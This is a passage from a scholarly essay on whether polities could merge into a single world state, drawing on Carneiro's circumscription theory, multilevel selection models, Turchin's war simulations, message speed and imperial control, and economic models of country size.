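Settling that requires knowing what causes the decline. Taagepera chose a constant rate because it was the simplest assumption and he had no theoretical reason to prefer another. He wrote that "extrapolation is not prediction", and that quantifying the mechanisms behind the trend "remains to be done". Without such a model, a forecaster has no basis for choosing which stretch of history to extend. N by population has been roughly flat since about AD 100, and extending that line never produces a world state. Papanikos (2026) starts in 1820, when modern sovereignty was taking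 shape, and finds a long-run increase in the number of sovereign states from then on.

At least one known cause of past growth has also run out, since hardly any empty land remains to absorb. Taagepera saw this as a good reason to doubt that polities could keep growing. Conquest and merger are still possible, but the curves give no separate estimate of how likely either is. Gleditsch faults the 2024 book for leaving out the change in attitudes to conquest since 1945, when respect for existing borders began to replace the convention that victors could keep the territory they took. He thinks further splits are more likely than any large expansion.

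## War and group competition as causes of larger societies

The forecasting curves show that polities became fewer and larger, but not why. The most thoroughly tested explanation is that stronger groups absorb weaker ones through war, and that groups whose members cooperate tend to be stronger. Whether war could reduce the number of polities to one depends on how it turned independent villages into subjects, and on what would hold the last polity together once it had no enemies.

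### Why defeated villages submitted

Carneiro argued that states originated through war. He rejected theories of voluntary union, in which villages merge because they all gain from it, for instance by running irrigation works too large for any one of them. He pointed out that in Mesopotamia, China and Mexico, states appeared well before large-scale irrigation. He also thought that no independent political unit had ever given up its sovereignty without outside pressure. But people have fought wars in many places where no state ever formed, so his theory needed a further condition.

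He found it by comparing the Amazon basin with the coast of Peru. In Amazonia, villages were at least 10 or 15 miles apart even in relatively crowded districts. They fought often, for revenge, prestige or the capture of women, but seldom over land, because there was plenty of it. Defeated villagers could move to another part of the forest and farm there about as well as before. The victors could not stop them from leaving, and so could not make them pay tribute. War therefore spread people out and kept villages independent.

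On the Peruvian coast, farmers lived in about 78 short, narrow valleys, each with mountains behind it, the sea in front and desert on both sides. Villages grew and split until they filled the valley. As land ran short, they began to fight over fields. Later they terraced and irrigated new land, but demand still grew faster than supply, and the wars became more frequent and intense. The losers had nowhere to go, so those allowed to stay owed the victors tribute, which meant growing more food, and sometimes they lost their independence entirely. The tribute fed rulers, warriors and officials. Villages became chiefdoms, chiefdoms conquered one another until one held the whole valley, and then the valleys fought one another. Carneiro admits that he inferred this sequence, though he thinks it fits the archaeology.

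Some chiefdoms arose in open country, which led Carneiro to add two more conditions. One is resource concentration. The Amazon's annual floods leave fertile silt along its banks, and the river is full of fish and turtles, so groups defeated in war often chose to submit rather than live a poorer life inland. The other is social circumscription, an idea from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, in which neighbours block escape as mountains do elsewhere. Among the Yanomamö of Venezuela, villages at the centre of the territory could not move away easily. They fought more, grew larger and had stronger headmen than villages at the edge, but they remained independent.

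In *The Circumscription Theory*, Carneiro (2012) conceded that natural barriers speed up the formation of states but are not essential to it, since the Olmec of southern Mexico and the Maya formed states without them. He also came to think that most chiefdoms began as alliances of villages that gave one war leader sweeping powers while the fighting lasted. As wars became almost continuous, the leader gained a loyal following of warriors and kept those powers in peacetime. If so, an alliance against a common enemy can become a government without conquering its members.

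### Population pressure and peaceful union

The weakest part of Carneiro's theory is population pressure. Peregrine (2012), in *Population Pressure Problems*, points out that population seems to have fallen just before states arose in lower Mesopotamia and in the Valley of Oaxaca in Mexico. Carneiro argues that the pressure can be hard to see. Farmers who used to rest a plot for 20 years may have to replant it after 12 to 15, even though most of their land still looks like forest. Peregrine objects that the theory can't be tested unless the pressure can be measured. He suggests that unpredictable shortages better explain the wars.

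Marcus (2012), in *The Formation of Political Hierarchies and the Loss of Autonomy*, explains the growth of larger polities by competition between rival centres rather than population pressure. In Oaxaca around 500 BC, the leaders of one chiefdom moved 2,000 followers to a mountaintop, Monte Albán, and began a defensive wall three kilometres long. Their rival Tilcajete, less than a day's journey away, doubled in size in response. After Monte Albán burned some of Tilcajete's main buildings in 330 BC, Tilcajete doubled again and built its own walls. Its people abandoned it only after another attack, in 30 BC. Rivalry had enlarged both sides long before Monte Albán won, and the victor ended up with a heartland of 2,150 square kilometres.

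In *Political Integration without Warfare*, Barry (2012) accepts that conquest or the threat of it is the usual route to larger polities, but gives the Iroquois League as an exception. Five peoples in what is now New York State formed the league and maintained it for centuries. Barry thinks peaceful union is more likely where communities share a language and beliefs, intermarry, trade and have ample resources. But the Iroquois had hostile neighbours, so their league does not show that a union can last without outside enemies.

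Barry also cites a sample of 105 societies that no outside power had pacified. On a scale of how often they fought outsiders, independent communities averaged 52 per cent of the maximum, communities with one level of government above them 61 per cent, and those with two or more levels 71 per cent. He uses these figures to argue that independent villages were not always at war. We would expect this pattern if war creates larger polities, but also if larger polities fight more.

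### How a costly trait can spread

Carneiro explains why the losers of a war join a larger unit, but not why people go on serving in its army and paying its taxes when each would do better by leaving this to others. One answer comes from the theory of cultural multilevel selection, which holds that habits of cooperation can lose ground within every group and still spread, because groups that have them grow at the expense of groups that don't.

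The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, separates these two effects. For groups that start at equal size, it is

Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) / W̄ + E(W ΔZ) / W̄

Here z is the share of a group's members who have the trait, and z̄ is the share in the whole population. W is the group's growth, measured as successors per member, and W̄ is the average of W. Successors can be children or anyone else who takes over a person's habits. The first term is selection between groups, which is positive if groups with more of the trait grow faster. The second is the average change within groups, with faster-growing groups counting for more.

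Suppose the trait is serving in a militia, and there are two groups of 100 people. In group A, 80 people serve, and in group B, 20 serve. Each person leaves one successor, plus a safety bonus equal to the share of their group that serves. Those who serve leave 0.2 fewer successors because of the risk and lost work.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving at the start | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
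| Successors of each person who serves | 1.6 | 1.0 | |
| Successors of each person who does not | 1.8 | 1.2 | |
| Serving in the next generation | 128 of 164 (78.0%) | 20 of 116 (17.2%) | 148 of 280 (52.9%) |

Service declines in both groups but rises overall because group A grows faster. In the equation, selection between groups adds 0.072 / 1.4 = 5.1 percentage points, and change within groups subtracts 0.032 / 1.4 = 2.3.

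If the groups had been more alike, with 55 people serving in one and 45 in the other, service would have fallen from 50 to 46.6 per cent. The outcome depends on the fraction of the variation in the trait that lies between groups, known as F_ST, which is 0.36 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. In this example, service spreads only if F_ST is greater than the cost to the person who serves divided by the benefit to the whole group, which is 0.2 / 1 = 0.2.

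Even in the first case the gain would not last, because group A would eventually make up almost the whole population, and service is declining inside group A. The trait continues to spread only if something keeps renewing the differences between groups, as when victors impose their customs on the people they conquer.

### The case against group selection

Biologists have long doubted that group selection is strong enough to matter, because migration and intermarriage mix genes and leave neighbouring groups too similar. The usual reply is that groups can stay culturally distinct despite migration, because newcomers can adopt local customs. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (2020) supports this with data on 49 cultural traits among 759 people from the Turkana, an East African herding people, and other ethnic groups. Average F_ST, the share of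 cultural variation that lies between groups, was between 0.087 and 0.215 for pairs of ethnic groups, but at most 0.058 for clans and territorial sections.

By the rule in the militia example, competition between these ethnic groups would spread a trait if its benefit to the group were about five to twelve times its cost to the individual. For clans, the benefit would have to be at least 17 times the cost. Traits that decide whether a people survives a war might well meet the lower requirement. But these ratios are averages over many traits, and the ratio for any one costly institution could be quite different.

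Part of the old dispute was about words, since *Price's equation made clear* (2020) shows that group selection and kin selection, in which a trait spreads because it helps relatives, are two descriptions of the same process. Price's equation also tracks change without identifying its causes. If a group with a larger militia grew faster only because it had better land, the term for selection between groups would still be positive.

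Nettle (2020) raises a more damaging objection in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, arguing that culture is a system of inheritance only metaphorically and that well-designed customs may owe more to biases in what people choose to adopt than to selection. For example, a king who copies a neighbour's tax system before losing a war spreads that system without any group being eliminated. At the other extreme, Carmel (2023) argues in *Human societal development* that human society increasingly works like a higher-level organism, with individuals as its parts. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) objects that people can become completely dependent on one another without their society becoming something that reproduces. Multilevel selection does not depend on Carmel's stronger claim, since it requires only that groups differ, grow at different rates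 and keep some of their differences over time.

### A simulation of the Old World

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) tested the theory by simulating where large states should have arisen in Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BC and AD 1500. The simulation divided the map into squares 100 kilometres across and started with an independent community in each farming square. A community could have "ultrasocial" traits, meaning costly norms and institutions that help large groups cooperate, such as a professional bureaucracy. Communities lost these traits far more easily than they gained them.

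Polities then attacked their neighbours. A polity's power grew with its size and its average number of ultrasocial traits, and mountains helped defenders. The chance that an attack succeeded was

(attacker's power − defender's power) / (attacker's power + defender's power)

or zero if the defender was stronger. An attacker three times as strong as the defender therefore won half the time, and one of equal strength always failed. After a conquest, the losing square sometimes took on the winner's traits. This was more likely if the attacker had more military technology, which started beside the Eurasian steppe and spread outwards, as chariots and cavalry did.

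Turchin and colleagues compared the simulation's results with historical maps of every polity larger than about 100,000 square kilometres. They calculated how often each of 2,647 farming squares lay inside such a polity in each of three thousand-year periods, which gave 7,941 figures to predict. They then switched off parts of the simulation to see how much each contributed.

| Version of the simulation | Variation explained |
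|---|---|
| Full version | 65% |
| Mountains have no effect | 48% |
| Military technology starts in random places | 17% |
| Military technology does not help spread the winner's traits | 16% |

The simulation is good at predicting where and roughly when large states appeared. It is much weaker evidence about why they held together, because the maps record only territory. Nobody measured the ultrasocial traits, so better weapons alone might have produced a similar map. The 7,941 figures are also far from independent, since neighbouring squares usually belonged to the same empires.

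Historical evidence also links large empires to the steppe, independently of the simulation. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* (Turchin and Gavrilets 2009) counts 65 empires before 1800 that exceeded a million square kilometres, over 90 per cent of which lay in or beside the dry belt from the Sahara to the Gobi. Thirteen of China's fourteen unifications started in the north, near the steppe. Turchin and Gavrilets argue that selection between groups is stronger where culturally distant peoples meet, because wars between them are deadlier. *Warfare and the Evolution of Social Complexity* provides some evidence for this. It compares the fates of conquered cities and reports that genocide was about ten times as common in wars on the steppe frontier as in wars between similar peoples.

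*Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) later tested rival explanations and found that these two factors were good predictors of where large, complex societies arose. The same team of four did the earlier study using a different statistical method, so this is not an independent replication.

### Rival causes in the Seshat data

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) compared war with other possible causes in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*. They used Seshat data on 373 societies in 35 regions, from 9600 BC to AD 1900. From conditions in each century, they tried to predict a society's scale (its population, territory and largest settlement combined), levels of hierarchy and sophistication of government a century later. They tested 17 possible causes, including irrigation, trade, public works, class divisions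 and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, in more than 100,000 combinations.

Only farming and war had consistent effects. Both the productivity of farming and how long ago a region had adopted it mattered. The two measures of war were the variety of weapons and armour a society used and the spread of iron and cavalry. The best models that replaced war with public works, trade and similar benefits did worse by 23 to 63 points on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra variables. A gap of more than 10 points leaves the worse model with essentially no support.

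The best models explained about 90 per cent of the variation, but much of that is because societies tend to resemble what they were a century earlier. Without the terms for a society's earlier state, the models explained between 58 and 71 per cent. In the equation for scale, the arrival of iron and cavalry together adds 0.32 to a society's scale within a century. One unit of scale is a tenfold increase in size, so this roughly doubles the society's size.

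Cavalry is useful evidence about cause and effect. Stateless people on the steppe invented mounted warfare, so large states cannot have caused it. In Hawaii, at least four chiefdoms ruled the islands when James Cook's expedition arrived in 1778. Soon after Western weapons became available, one chief, Kamehameha I, used them to unite the archipelago.

For the size of polities, however, the result relies heavily on iron and cavalry. The broader measure of weapons and armour had no statistically significant effect on size, although it did on hierarchy and government. Iron also made better farm tools, as Turchin and colleagues acknowledge, so its effect is not purely military. And because iron and cavalry spread across Eurasia and Africa in connected waves, the societies they reached are not independent cases.

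The data are another weakness. Turchin and colleagues filled gaps in the records with multiple imputation, a method that estimates missing values repeatedly from the known ones. Other studies are little help as a check because most use the same source. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* found that six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity it reviewed drew on Seshat, so a coding mistake could affect all six. Neither of Turchin's tests covers the period after 1900, so they cannot show whether war still makes states larger.

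### The last merger

In principle, the stronger of the last two powers could conquer the other, as Monte Albán conquered Tilcajete. The singleton hypothesis then faces a difficulty, because with only one group left, the term for selection between groups in the Price equation is zero. If the two groups in the militia example had merged at the start into one group of 200, the share of people serving would have fallen from 50 to 46.4 per cent in the next generation and kept falling.

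Turchin and Gavrilets conclude that a world state would soon break up because it would have no outside threat to keep it united. The 2013 simulation also suggests this, because in it a polity's risk of disintegrating rises with its size and falls with its average number of ultrasocial traits. A world state would be as large as possible and would have no rivals whose competition kept those traits common. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* (2021) notes that many real societies shrank because they did not develop the institutions needed to control larger areas.

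Administration would be less of an obstacle. In six historical empires, Turchin and Gavrilets found about one extra level of administration for each tenfold increase in population. France before the Revolution had five levels for some 20 million people, so at that rate the whole world would need only two or three more.

Carneiro's theory suggests that a world state might last longer than Turchin and Gavrilets expect. Defeated villages in Peru submitted because they could not leave, and nobody could leave a world state. Carneiro suggests that the Nile valley's sharper boundaries help to explain why Egypt stayed united much longer than Babylonia. But rebels can stay where they are and stop paying tribute, as the lesser chiefdom under Coosa did. Rebels against a world state, however, would have no foreign power to arm or shelter them.

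The argument from selection also doesn't show how fast cooperation would decline. The fall of 3.6 percentage points per generation in the merged group comes from invented numbers, and a real decline could take centuries. The argument assumes that cooperating continues to leave individuals with fewer successors, which a government can change. If the merged group imposed a fine equivalent to 0.3 successors on everyone who did not serve, those who served would have an advantage of 0.1 successors, and service would spread even without an enemy. The government would then have to keep its enforcers honest, since they could profit by selling exemptions.

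A shared danger could partly replace an enemy. The most obvious is the damage modern weapons would do if the world split again, though fear of it might fade after a long peace. Competition between provinces could also preserve some good institutions, because people could move to better-run provinces and other provinces could copy them. It would help the central government less, because a province that kept its taxes for itself might outcompete the others.

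Turchin and Gavrilets allow that people might find a new basis for large-scale cooperation, though they do not expect the historical trend to produce one automatically. Nettle's objection makes finding one more plausible. If people adopt institutions largely because they see them working, they might keep them for the same reason, even with no rival state left to punish failure.

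## Communication, distance and the size of a governable territory

A world state might need few extra levels of administration, but these would help only if distant officials did what the central government wanted. For most of history, rulers could not easily tell whether they were obeyed. Messages took weeks or months, and local officials always knew more than the ruler. The telegraph nearly eliminated the delay but did much less to close the gap in knowledge.

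### The governor problem

If a revolt breaks out ten days' ride from the capital, the governor must wait at least twenty days for the ruler's orders. A governor who waits that long may lose the province, so the ruler has to let governors raise troops and spend money without asking first. But a governor with these powers can also keep the taxes or declare independence.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal) who can't fully observe what the agent does. In *Size and Dynastic Decline*, a study of Qing China, Sng (2011) argues that size worsens the problem for reasons beyond slow messages. A big country has many climates, crops and levels of income, so local officials have to adapt the ruler's policies. When an official departs from his orders, the ruler can't easily tell whether he is corrupt or sensible. Nor can the ruler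 punish everyone who looks guilty, because honest officials who fear a false accusation will leave the service.

*A model for the emergence of geopolitical division* (2010) builds on the sociologist Randall Collins's theory of where distance stops a state's expansion. Conquest brings a state more resources, but beyond a critical distance from the centre of power, the costs of holding territory rise faster than the benefits.

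### A simple model

Let v be the speed of a message in kilometres a day, and T the longest time a ruler can tolerate between a governor's report and the arrival of the reply. If the court answers at once, the only delay is the journey there and back, so the governable radius is

R = vT / 2

The area inside that radius grows with the square of the speed, so messages that travel twice as fast allow four times the territory.

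Choosing T is the difficult part. In *Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires*, Marchetti and Ausubel (2013) examined 20 empires and concluded that they stopped growing at about 14 days' travel from the capital by the fastest means available. The round trip is then 28 days, so T is 28 days and R is 14v.

| Message carrier | Speed (km a day) | Radius (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller on foot, Persian empire | 30 | 420 |
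| News from Wuchang to Beijing, 1853 | 125 | 1,750 |
| Inca runners in relay | about 140 | 2,000 |
| Persian mounted relay | 280 | 3,900 |
| Mongol mounted relay at its fastest | 300 | 4,200 |
| Telegraph | Almost instant | Whole Earth |

The walking speed comes from Herodotus, as reproduced on the ancient-history website Livius. He estimated that the 2,500-kilometre walk from Sardis, near the Aegean, to Susa, in what is now Iran, took about ninety days. Mounted couriers could cover the same road in about nine days, according to TheCollector's *How Cyrus the Great Built the First Empire-Wide Postal System*. The Mongol figure comes from the blogger Eleanor Konik. The Inca speed is inferred from Marchetti and Ausubel's statement that runners could reach Cuzco from the farthest frontier in 14 days, and from the empire's length of some 4,000 kilometres, with Cuzco near the middle.

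The telegraph is more than fast enough to bring the whole planet within the limit. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so a message would only need to travel 1,430 kilometres a day, or about 60 kilometres an hour without stopping.

The model does fairly well at walking speed. A circle with a radius of 420 kilometres covers 0.55 million square kilometres, and no state before 650 BC exceeded 1.1 million. The model does badly for mounted relays, because the Persian circle would cover about 48 million square kilometres and the actual empire covered 5.5 million. The difference is partly due to seas, deserts and rivals, and partly to soldiers travelling much more slowly than messages. The king at Susa could learn of a revolt in Sardis within nine days, but troops walking there at Herodotus's pace would have needed three months.

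Routes also matter. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *Empire Shapes, Languages, and Reigns*, find that Rome's borders largely fit a rule of 400 kilometres inland and 2,200 kilometres from Rome. The inland figure is close to a two-week walk, though this may be a coincidence.

The 14-day rule is doubtful. Marchetti and Ausubel picked their 20 empires from a list of more than 150, and they admit that Britain and Spain, two of the largest, broke the rule by relying on viceroys. They trace the 28-day cycle to a prehistoric habit of renewing the social hierarchy every month when women were fertile, which they call a "daring anthropological leap". They also think a global empire may be only a couple of generations away, since aeroplanes can reach anywhere in under two weeks, but that would follow only if travel time were the only limit on the size of empires.

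### Runner, Rider and Engineer empires

Taagepera and Nemčok use message speed to divide the history of large states into three periods. In *More People, Fewer States* they list 98 major empires: 20 Runner empires between 3000 and 600 BC, 66 Rider empires between 600 BC and AD 1800, and 12 Engineer empires since then. Runner empires, such as Egypt, relied on messengers on foot, while Rider empires, such as Persia, used mounted couriers. *Engineer Empires (From 1800 Onward)* explains that steamships then removed the limit set by horses and sails, and the telegraph later made communication almost instantaneous.

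*From Populations to Empires and the Role of Technology* attributes the growth of the largest empires partly to speed and partly to rulers' increasing skill in delegating power. It distinguishes "people empires", which held densely settled land, from the thinly populated "area empires" that nomads created in the Rider period. One area empire, that of the Xiongnu on the steppe north of China, far exceeded Persia's record area, but only briefly.

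The first transition is hard to interpret because horses carried soldiers as well as letters. According to *More People, Fewer States*, the Assyrians had added cavalry to their chariots by 665 BC, shortly before Persia's expansion, so faster messages and faster armies arrived at nearly the same time. Given Turchin and colleagues' evidence on cavalry, we would expect larger states even if messages had not become faster.

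Message speed also explains little of the variation in empire size within the Rider period. Mongol couriers were hardly faster than Persian ones, but the Mongol empire was more than four times as large. In the late 1100s, shortly before the Mongol conquests, the world's largest empire covered only 2.3 million square kilometres. Taagepera sees no difference in kind between the Mongols' technology and organisation and those of the Persians seventeen centuries earlier. Mounted relays seem to have raised the limit on an empire's size without determining how close any particular empire came to it.

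### Persian satraps and Chinese watchdogs

Herodotus compared the Persian relay to a torch race. One rider carried the message to the next, who took it on with a fresh horse, in any weather and by day or night. The road from Sardis to Susa had 111 stages with resting places, and guard posts at gates and river crossings. Colburn (2013), in *Connectivity and Communication in the Achaemenid Empire*, argues from the roads and the relay that the empire's size impeded communication less than historians often assume.

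Even so, the kings left the provinces to governors rather than running them from Susa. King (2025), in *How to Rule an Ancient Empire*, describes about two dozen of these governors, called satraps, who lived like minor kings. They collected taxes and kept a share, maintained the roads, and led armies when necessary. Many were the king's relatives, in-laws or old friends. As long as they kept the peace and sent the taxes they owed, the king let them enrich themselves. He sent inspectors, known as "the eyes and ears of the king", to tour the provinces.

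The king also travelled with his whole court, which Salaris (2025), in *‘Royal’ road, ‘royal’ needs*, describes moving between capitals with the seasons and receiving local elites along the way. Ancient writers put the convoy in the thousands, and Salaris assumes 20,000 people in calculations. A convoy that large needed wide roads, gentle slopes and large camps. The relay could carry a satrap's reports to the king, but these visits let him deal with local leaders who might give a different account.

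A few centuries later, Chinese rulers under the Qin dynasty divided provincial authority among a civil governor, a military commander and an inspector, who watched one another. A governor who wanted to rebel would have needed the commander's soldiers and the inspector's silence, and either man could gain by reporting him. Chinese rulers also rotated officials frequently, so that none could build up a local following. But divided command can slow the response to an invasion, and an official who moves every few years never learns much about the place he governs.

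### Taxes and distance in Qing China

Sng tested whether control weakened with distance, using data on Chinese prefectures in 1820. He measured each prefecture's distance to Beijing, following the imperial postal routes from the provincial capital onwards, and compared it with the official land tax per person and the number of counties per 10,000 square kilometres. The county was the lowest level of formal administration and collected the land tax, so a region with few counties had few local officials.

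Both measures fell with distance from Beijing after he allowed for population density, and both results were significant at the 1 per cent level. The result for counties held when he dropped every prefecture more than 2,000 kilometres away, about a third of the total. To check whether the Qing had inherited the pattern from earlier dynasties, he measured distance from the former capitals Kaifeng and Nanjing instead, and found little or no effect. The published version, Sng (2014), reports the same conclusion, that the state taxed and administered lightly, especially far from Beijing.

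Sng attributes the lower taxes in distant regions to weak supervision. Officials far from Beijing could extort more from taxpayers, so the emperor had to ask for less or risk a revolt. The comparison can't fully establish this, because distant prefectures also differed in other ways. Parts of the south-west, for example, had come under regular administration much later than the north. Still, Beijing's control was weak even well inside the border.

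### The British Empire after the telegraph

If slow messages were the main limit on empires, the British Empire should have been the most secure large empire in history. Communications had become much faster even before the telegraph. *Shrinking the world* (Kaukiainen 2001) finds that by 1860 dispatches took on average about a third as long as they had around 1820. The British used new telegraph lines in India to help suppress the revolt of 1857, and *A Double-Edged Sword* (Headrick 2010) describes how they then hurried to lay cables from England to India and around Africa. Enthusiasts for the empire compared these cables to Roman roads and expected them to create permanent ties.

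The British Empire reached its greatest extent in 1925, with about 24 per cent of the world's land, but stayed above half of its maximum size for only 110 years. The median for large polities in Taagepera's data is 130 years, and most of those had relied on horses. India became independent in 1947 and most of the remaining colonies followed within about two decades, even though telegraph, telephone and radio links worked throughout that period.

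Distance may have caused problems that telegraph cables could not solve. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) fits growth curves to the areas of past empires and estimates how fast the limits on growth build up. These limits typically build up faster in overseas empires than in land empires, although the Qing and Delhi empires are exceptions. The curves don't identify the limits, so they can't show whether the cause was transport, cost or resistance.

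The British case is better explained by the public's access to the telegraph. Persia's couriers had carried messages only for the king, so his orders could travel faster than any conspirator's message. In British India the public could also send telegrams, and *Of Codes and Coda* (Lahiri Choudhury, 2010) discusses how nationalists used them to subvert imperial control. The cables also brought news that the government would have preferred to keep out. Headrick notes that Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 galvanised Indian nationalists, who could read that an Asian country had beaten a European empire.

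The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis had offered a broader theory of this kind in *Empire and Communications* (1950) and *The Bias of Communication* (1951). He thought that heavy, durable media such as stone and clay favour continuity over time, which strengthens priesthoods and tradition, while light media such as papyrus and paper favour control over space, which strengthens administrators and armies. In his view, a lasting empire needs a balance of the two. Persia fits this reasonably well, since its officials kept accounts on clay at Persepolis and sent letters on leather. But the theory is difficult to test, because almost every empire used several media, and a historian who knows how long an empire lasted can always fit the judgement of whether its media were in balance to that outcome.

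Innis also thought that printing in everyday languages had encouraged nationalism, and much of later history supports this. Newspapers let people who would never meet follow the same events and think of themselves as one nation. Colonial schools trained clerks and lawyers for the government, but they also gave people from distant provinces a common language. The Indian National Congress, founded in 1885, conducted its early business in English. Radio reached people who could not read. Innis expected it to favour centralisation, but from 1953 Cairo's *Voice of the Arabs* used it to broadcast against British and French rule.

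The same technologies have also united countries. French schools and railways helped turn speakers of many dialects into French citizens, and in 1863 Russia sent troops along its new railway to Warsaw to crush a Polish revolt. But in much of nineteenth-century Europe, separatism became more likely after the first railway reached a minority region. Lines between the region's towns helped its people organise, while faster travel from the capital helped the state. Faster communication therefore makes a very large polity possible, but its survival depends partly on who else can use the network and what they want.

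### How much a centre can know

Instant reports do not help a ruler who can't check them or has no time to read them. Sng's tax figures show how this problem can grow while distance stays the same. China's population roughly tripled between 1650 and 1850, and over the same period the share of people the state's revenue could support fell from 9.6 to 2.3 per cent. Sng argues that a larger economy gave officials more to steal, while the emperor could supervise them no better than before. Rising prices also reduced the real value of taxes fixed in silver. Sng and Moriguchi find that in Japan, which was far smaller, government revenue grew along with the population, while Qing revenue shrank after 1750.

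Economists argued about the same limit in the debate over central planning. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not plan rationally, because without markets for factories and machines it would have no prices to compare their uses with. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising them when there were shortages and lowering them when there were surpluses.

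Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that planners would lack the necessary facts, however well they could calculate. Much useful knowledge concerns particular places and moments, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship has room for more cargo. It changes constantly, and the people who have it often can't put it into a statistical report. Prices let them act on it without telling anyone. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, even if they don't know what caused the shortage.

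Lange wrote in the 1960s that a computer could solve the equations for planning an economy in less than a second. That answers the objection that the calculation is too hard, but not Hayek's point that the facts it requires are dispersed among many people. Soviet planners had telephones and eventually computers, but factory managers understated what they could produce in order to get easier targets. Like Persian satraps, the managers knew more about local conditions than the central government did. AI may let a government process and check more information, but the people who supply it would still have reasons to distort it.

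Rulers can avoid much of the problem by making fewer decisions themselves. *More People, Fewer States* estimates that 90 per cent of Egypt's produce passed through state stores, and perhaps 83 per cent in Sumerian city-states. This central management may have begun to decline under the Hittites and Assyrians. Persia left most decisions to its satraps, and Rome allowed more local autonomy than Han China did. A world state that controlled only organised violence, as Wendt proposes, would need far less local knowledge than a planned world economy. It would still have to detect secret armies, and the provinces hiding them would know more than the centre.

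Faster communication also reduces one advantage of political union by helping separate countries coordinate through markets. Andrabi, Bharat and Kuehlwein (2021) cite research on wheat prices in Chicago and Liverpool after a telegraph cable connected the United States and Britain in 1866. The price difference shrank to the cost of transport, although the two cities remained under separate governments.

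## Why the number of states rose after 1945

The number of states fell during the nineteenth century while trade grew and messages travelled faster. After 1945 the number rose, even though trade and communication grew faster still. *Globalization and Political Structure* (Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura, 2022) counts 125 sovereign states in 1820, 54 on the eve of the First World War and more than 190 today. A sustained rise makes the singleton hypothesis less probable, but how much less depends on the cause. The rise may not continue if it came only from the collapse of a few empires, but if states no longer gain much from being large, the main reason for expecting them to keep growing has gone.

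### How the counts differ

Whether the number of states fell in the nineteenth century depends on what counts as a state. The lecture slides *The Size and Number of Nations* (2013) list only 38 states in 1815 and show an almost unbroken rise since 1861. Much of the gap between this count and higher ones probably comes from Asia and Africa. Some historical lists include a polity only if European powers exchanged diplomats with it, which leaves out many independent kingdoms. When Europeans conquered those kingdoms, the number of independent states fell, even if no European government had recognised them. The higher starting figure is therefore better for assessing the singleton hypothesis, which is about who actually rules.

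*Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries* (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2004) gives 76 independent countries in 1946 and 193 in 2002, including Taiwan and the Vatican. Membership of the United Nations rose more steeply, from 51 to 193, but this exaggerates the change because some existing states, including Germany, Japan and Switzerland, joined later.

### Decolonisation and the communist federations

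Most of the new states had been colonies. The number of states rose by 117 between 1946 and 2002. Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, puts the number of new states since 1990 at just over twenty, so more than 90 came before 1990. India and Pakistan became independent in 1947, and 17 African countries did so in 1960. Portugal gave up its African colonies in the mid-1970s, and many small islands in the Caribbean and the Pacific became states at about the same time.

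When empires broke up, their colonies usually kept their existing borders instead of combining into a few large states. French West Africa became eight countries. Two of them, Senegal and what is now Mali, tried a federation that broke up within months of independence. The West Indies Federation lasted four years, and the union of Egypt and Syria lasted just over three. In 1964 African governments agreed to respect the borders they had inherited, which discouraged both mergers and further splits.

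The second wave came when the communist federations collapsed. The Soviet Union became fifteen states in 1991, Czechoslovakia split peacefully at the end of 1992, and Yugoslavia broke up in a series of wars. These federations also already had internal borders and regional governments that could take over. Spolaore cites research suggesting that this made the Soviet and Yugoslav breakups much easier. Eritrea left Ethiopia in 1993, and South Sudan, the newest UN member, left Sudan in 2011.

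### The economics of country size

Economists explain the size of countries by a trade-off. A large country spreads the cost of courts, embassies and an army over more taxpayers, and it can help a region in recession with money from the others. Alesina and colleagues cite evidence that government spending takes a smaller share of national income in more populous countries. But all citizens have to live under the same foreign policy and much of the same law, even if they want different ones. Spolaore contrasts this with tastes in sandwiches, where a country gains if some people like turkey and others chicken, because they can buy different ones.

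Alesina and Spolaore (2000) turn this into a simple model in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*. The world's people are spread evenly along a line of length 1, and those who live far apart want different things from government. N countries of equal size divide the line, each with its government in the middle. Each government costs K however many people share it, so each person pays NK in tax. Someone at distance l from their government also loses gl in well-being, where g measures how much people mind being governed by others who want different things.

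Distances within a country run from zero to 1/(2N) and average 1/(4N). Leaving war aside for now, the average person therefore bears a cost of

g/(4N) + NK

An additional country brings governments closer to the people but raises taxes. The efficient number of countries is the one at which these two effects balance:

g/(4N²) = K

N = √(g/4K)

If people become more different, the efficient number rises. If government becomes more expensive to set up, it falls.

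Voters may choose more countries than this. Suppose K is 1 and g is 6, in thousands of dollars, and one government rules the whole line. Citizens vote on whether to split the line in half.

| | One country | Two countries |
|---|---|---|
| Tax per person | 1 | 2 |
| Average cost of distance | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Average total cost | 2.5 | 2.75 |

The split makes the average person worse off by 0.25, but 58 per cent would vote for it. Everyone in the outer quarters of the line, half of the population, would save 1.5 in distance and pay only 1 more in tax, and some people closer to the middle would gain too. A person at the exact centre would lose 2.5, but their vote would count the same as anyone else's.

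The same thing happens with any number of countries. Going from N to N + 1 raises everyone's tax by K. It reduces the average distance to a government by 1/(4N(N + 1)), but the median reduction is twice as large, because most people gain a little and a few near the old capitals lose a lot. A majority therefore keeps adding countries until the number is close to

N = √(g/2K)

Voters would choose √2 times the efficient number of countries, or about 41 per cent more. If g were 40,000 times K, the efficient number would be 100 and voters would choose 141.

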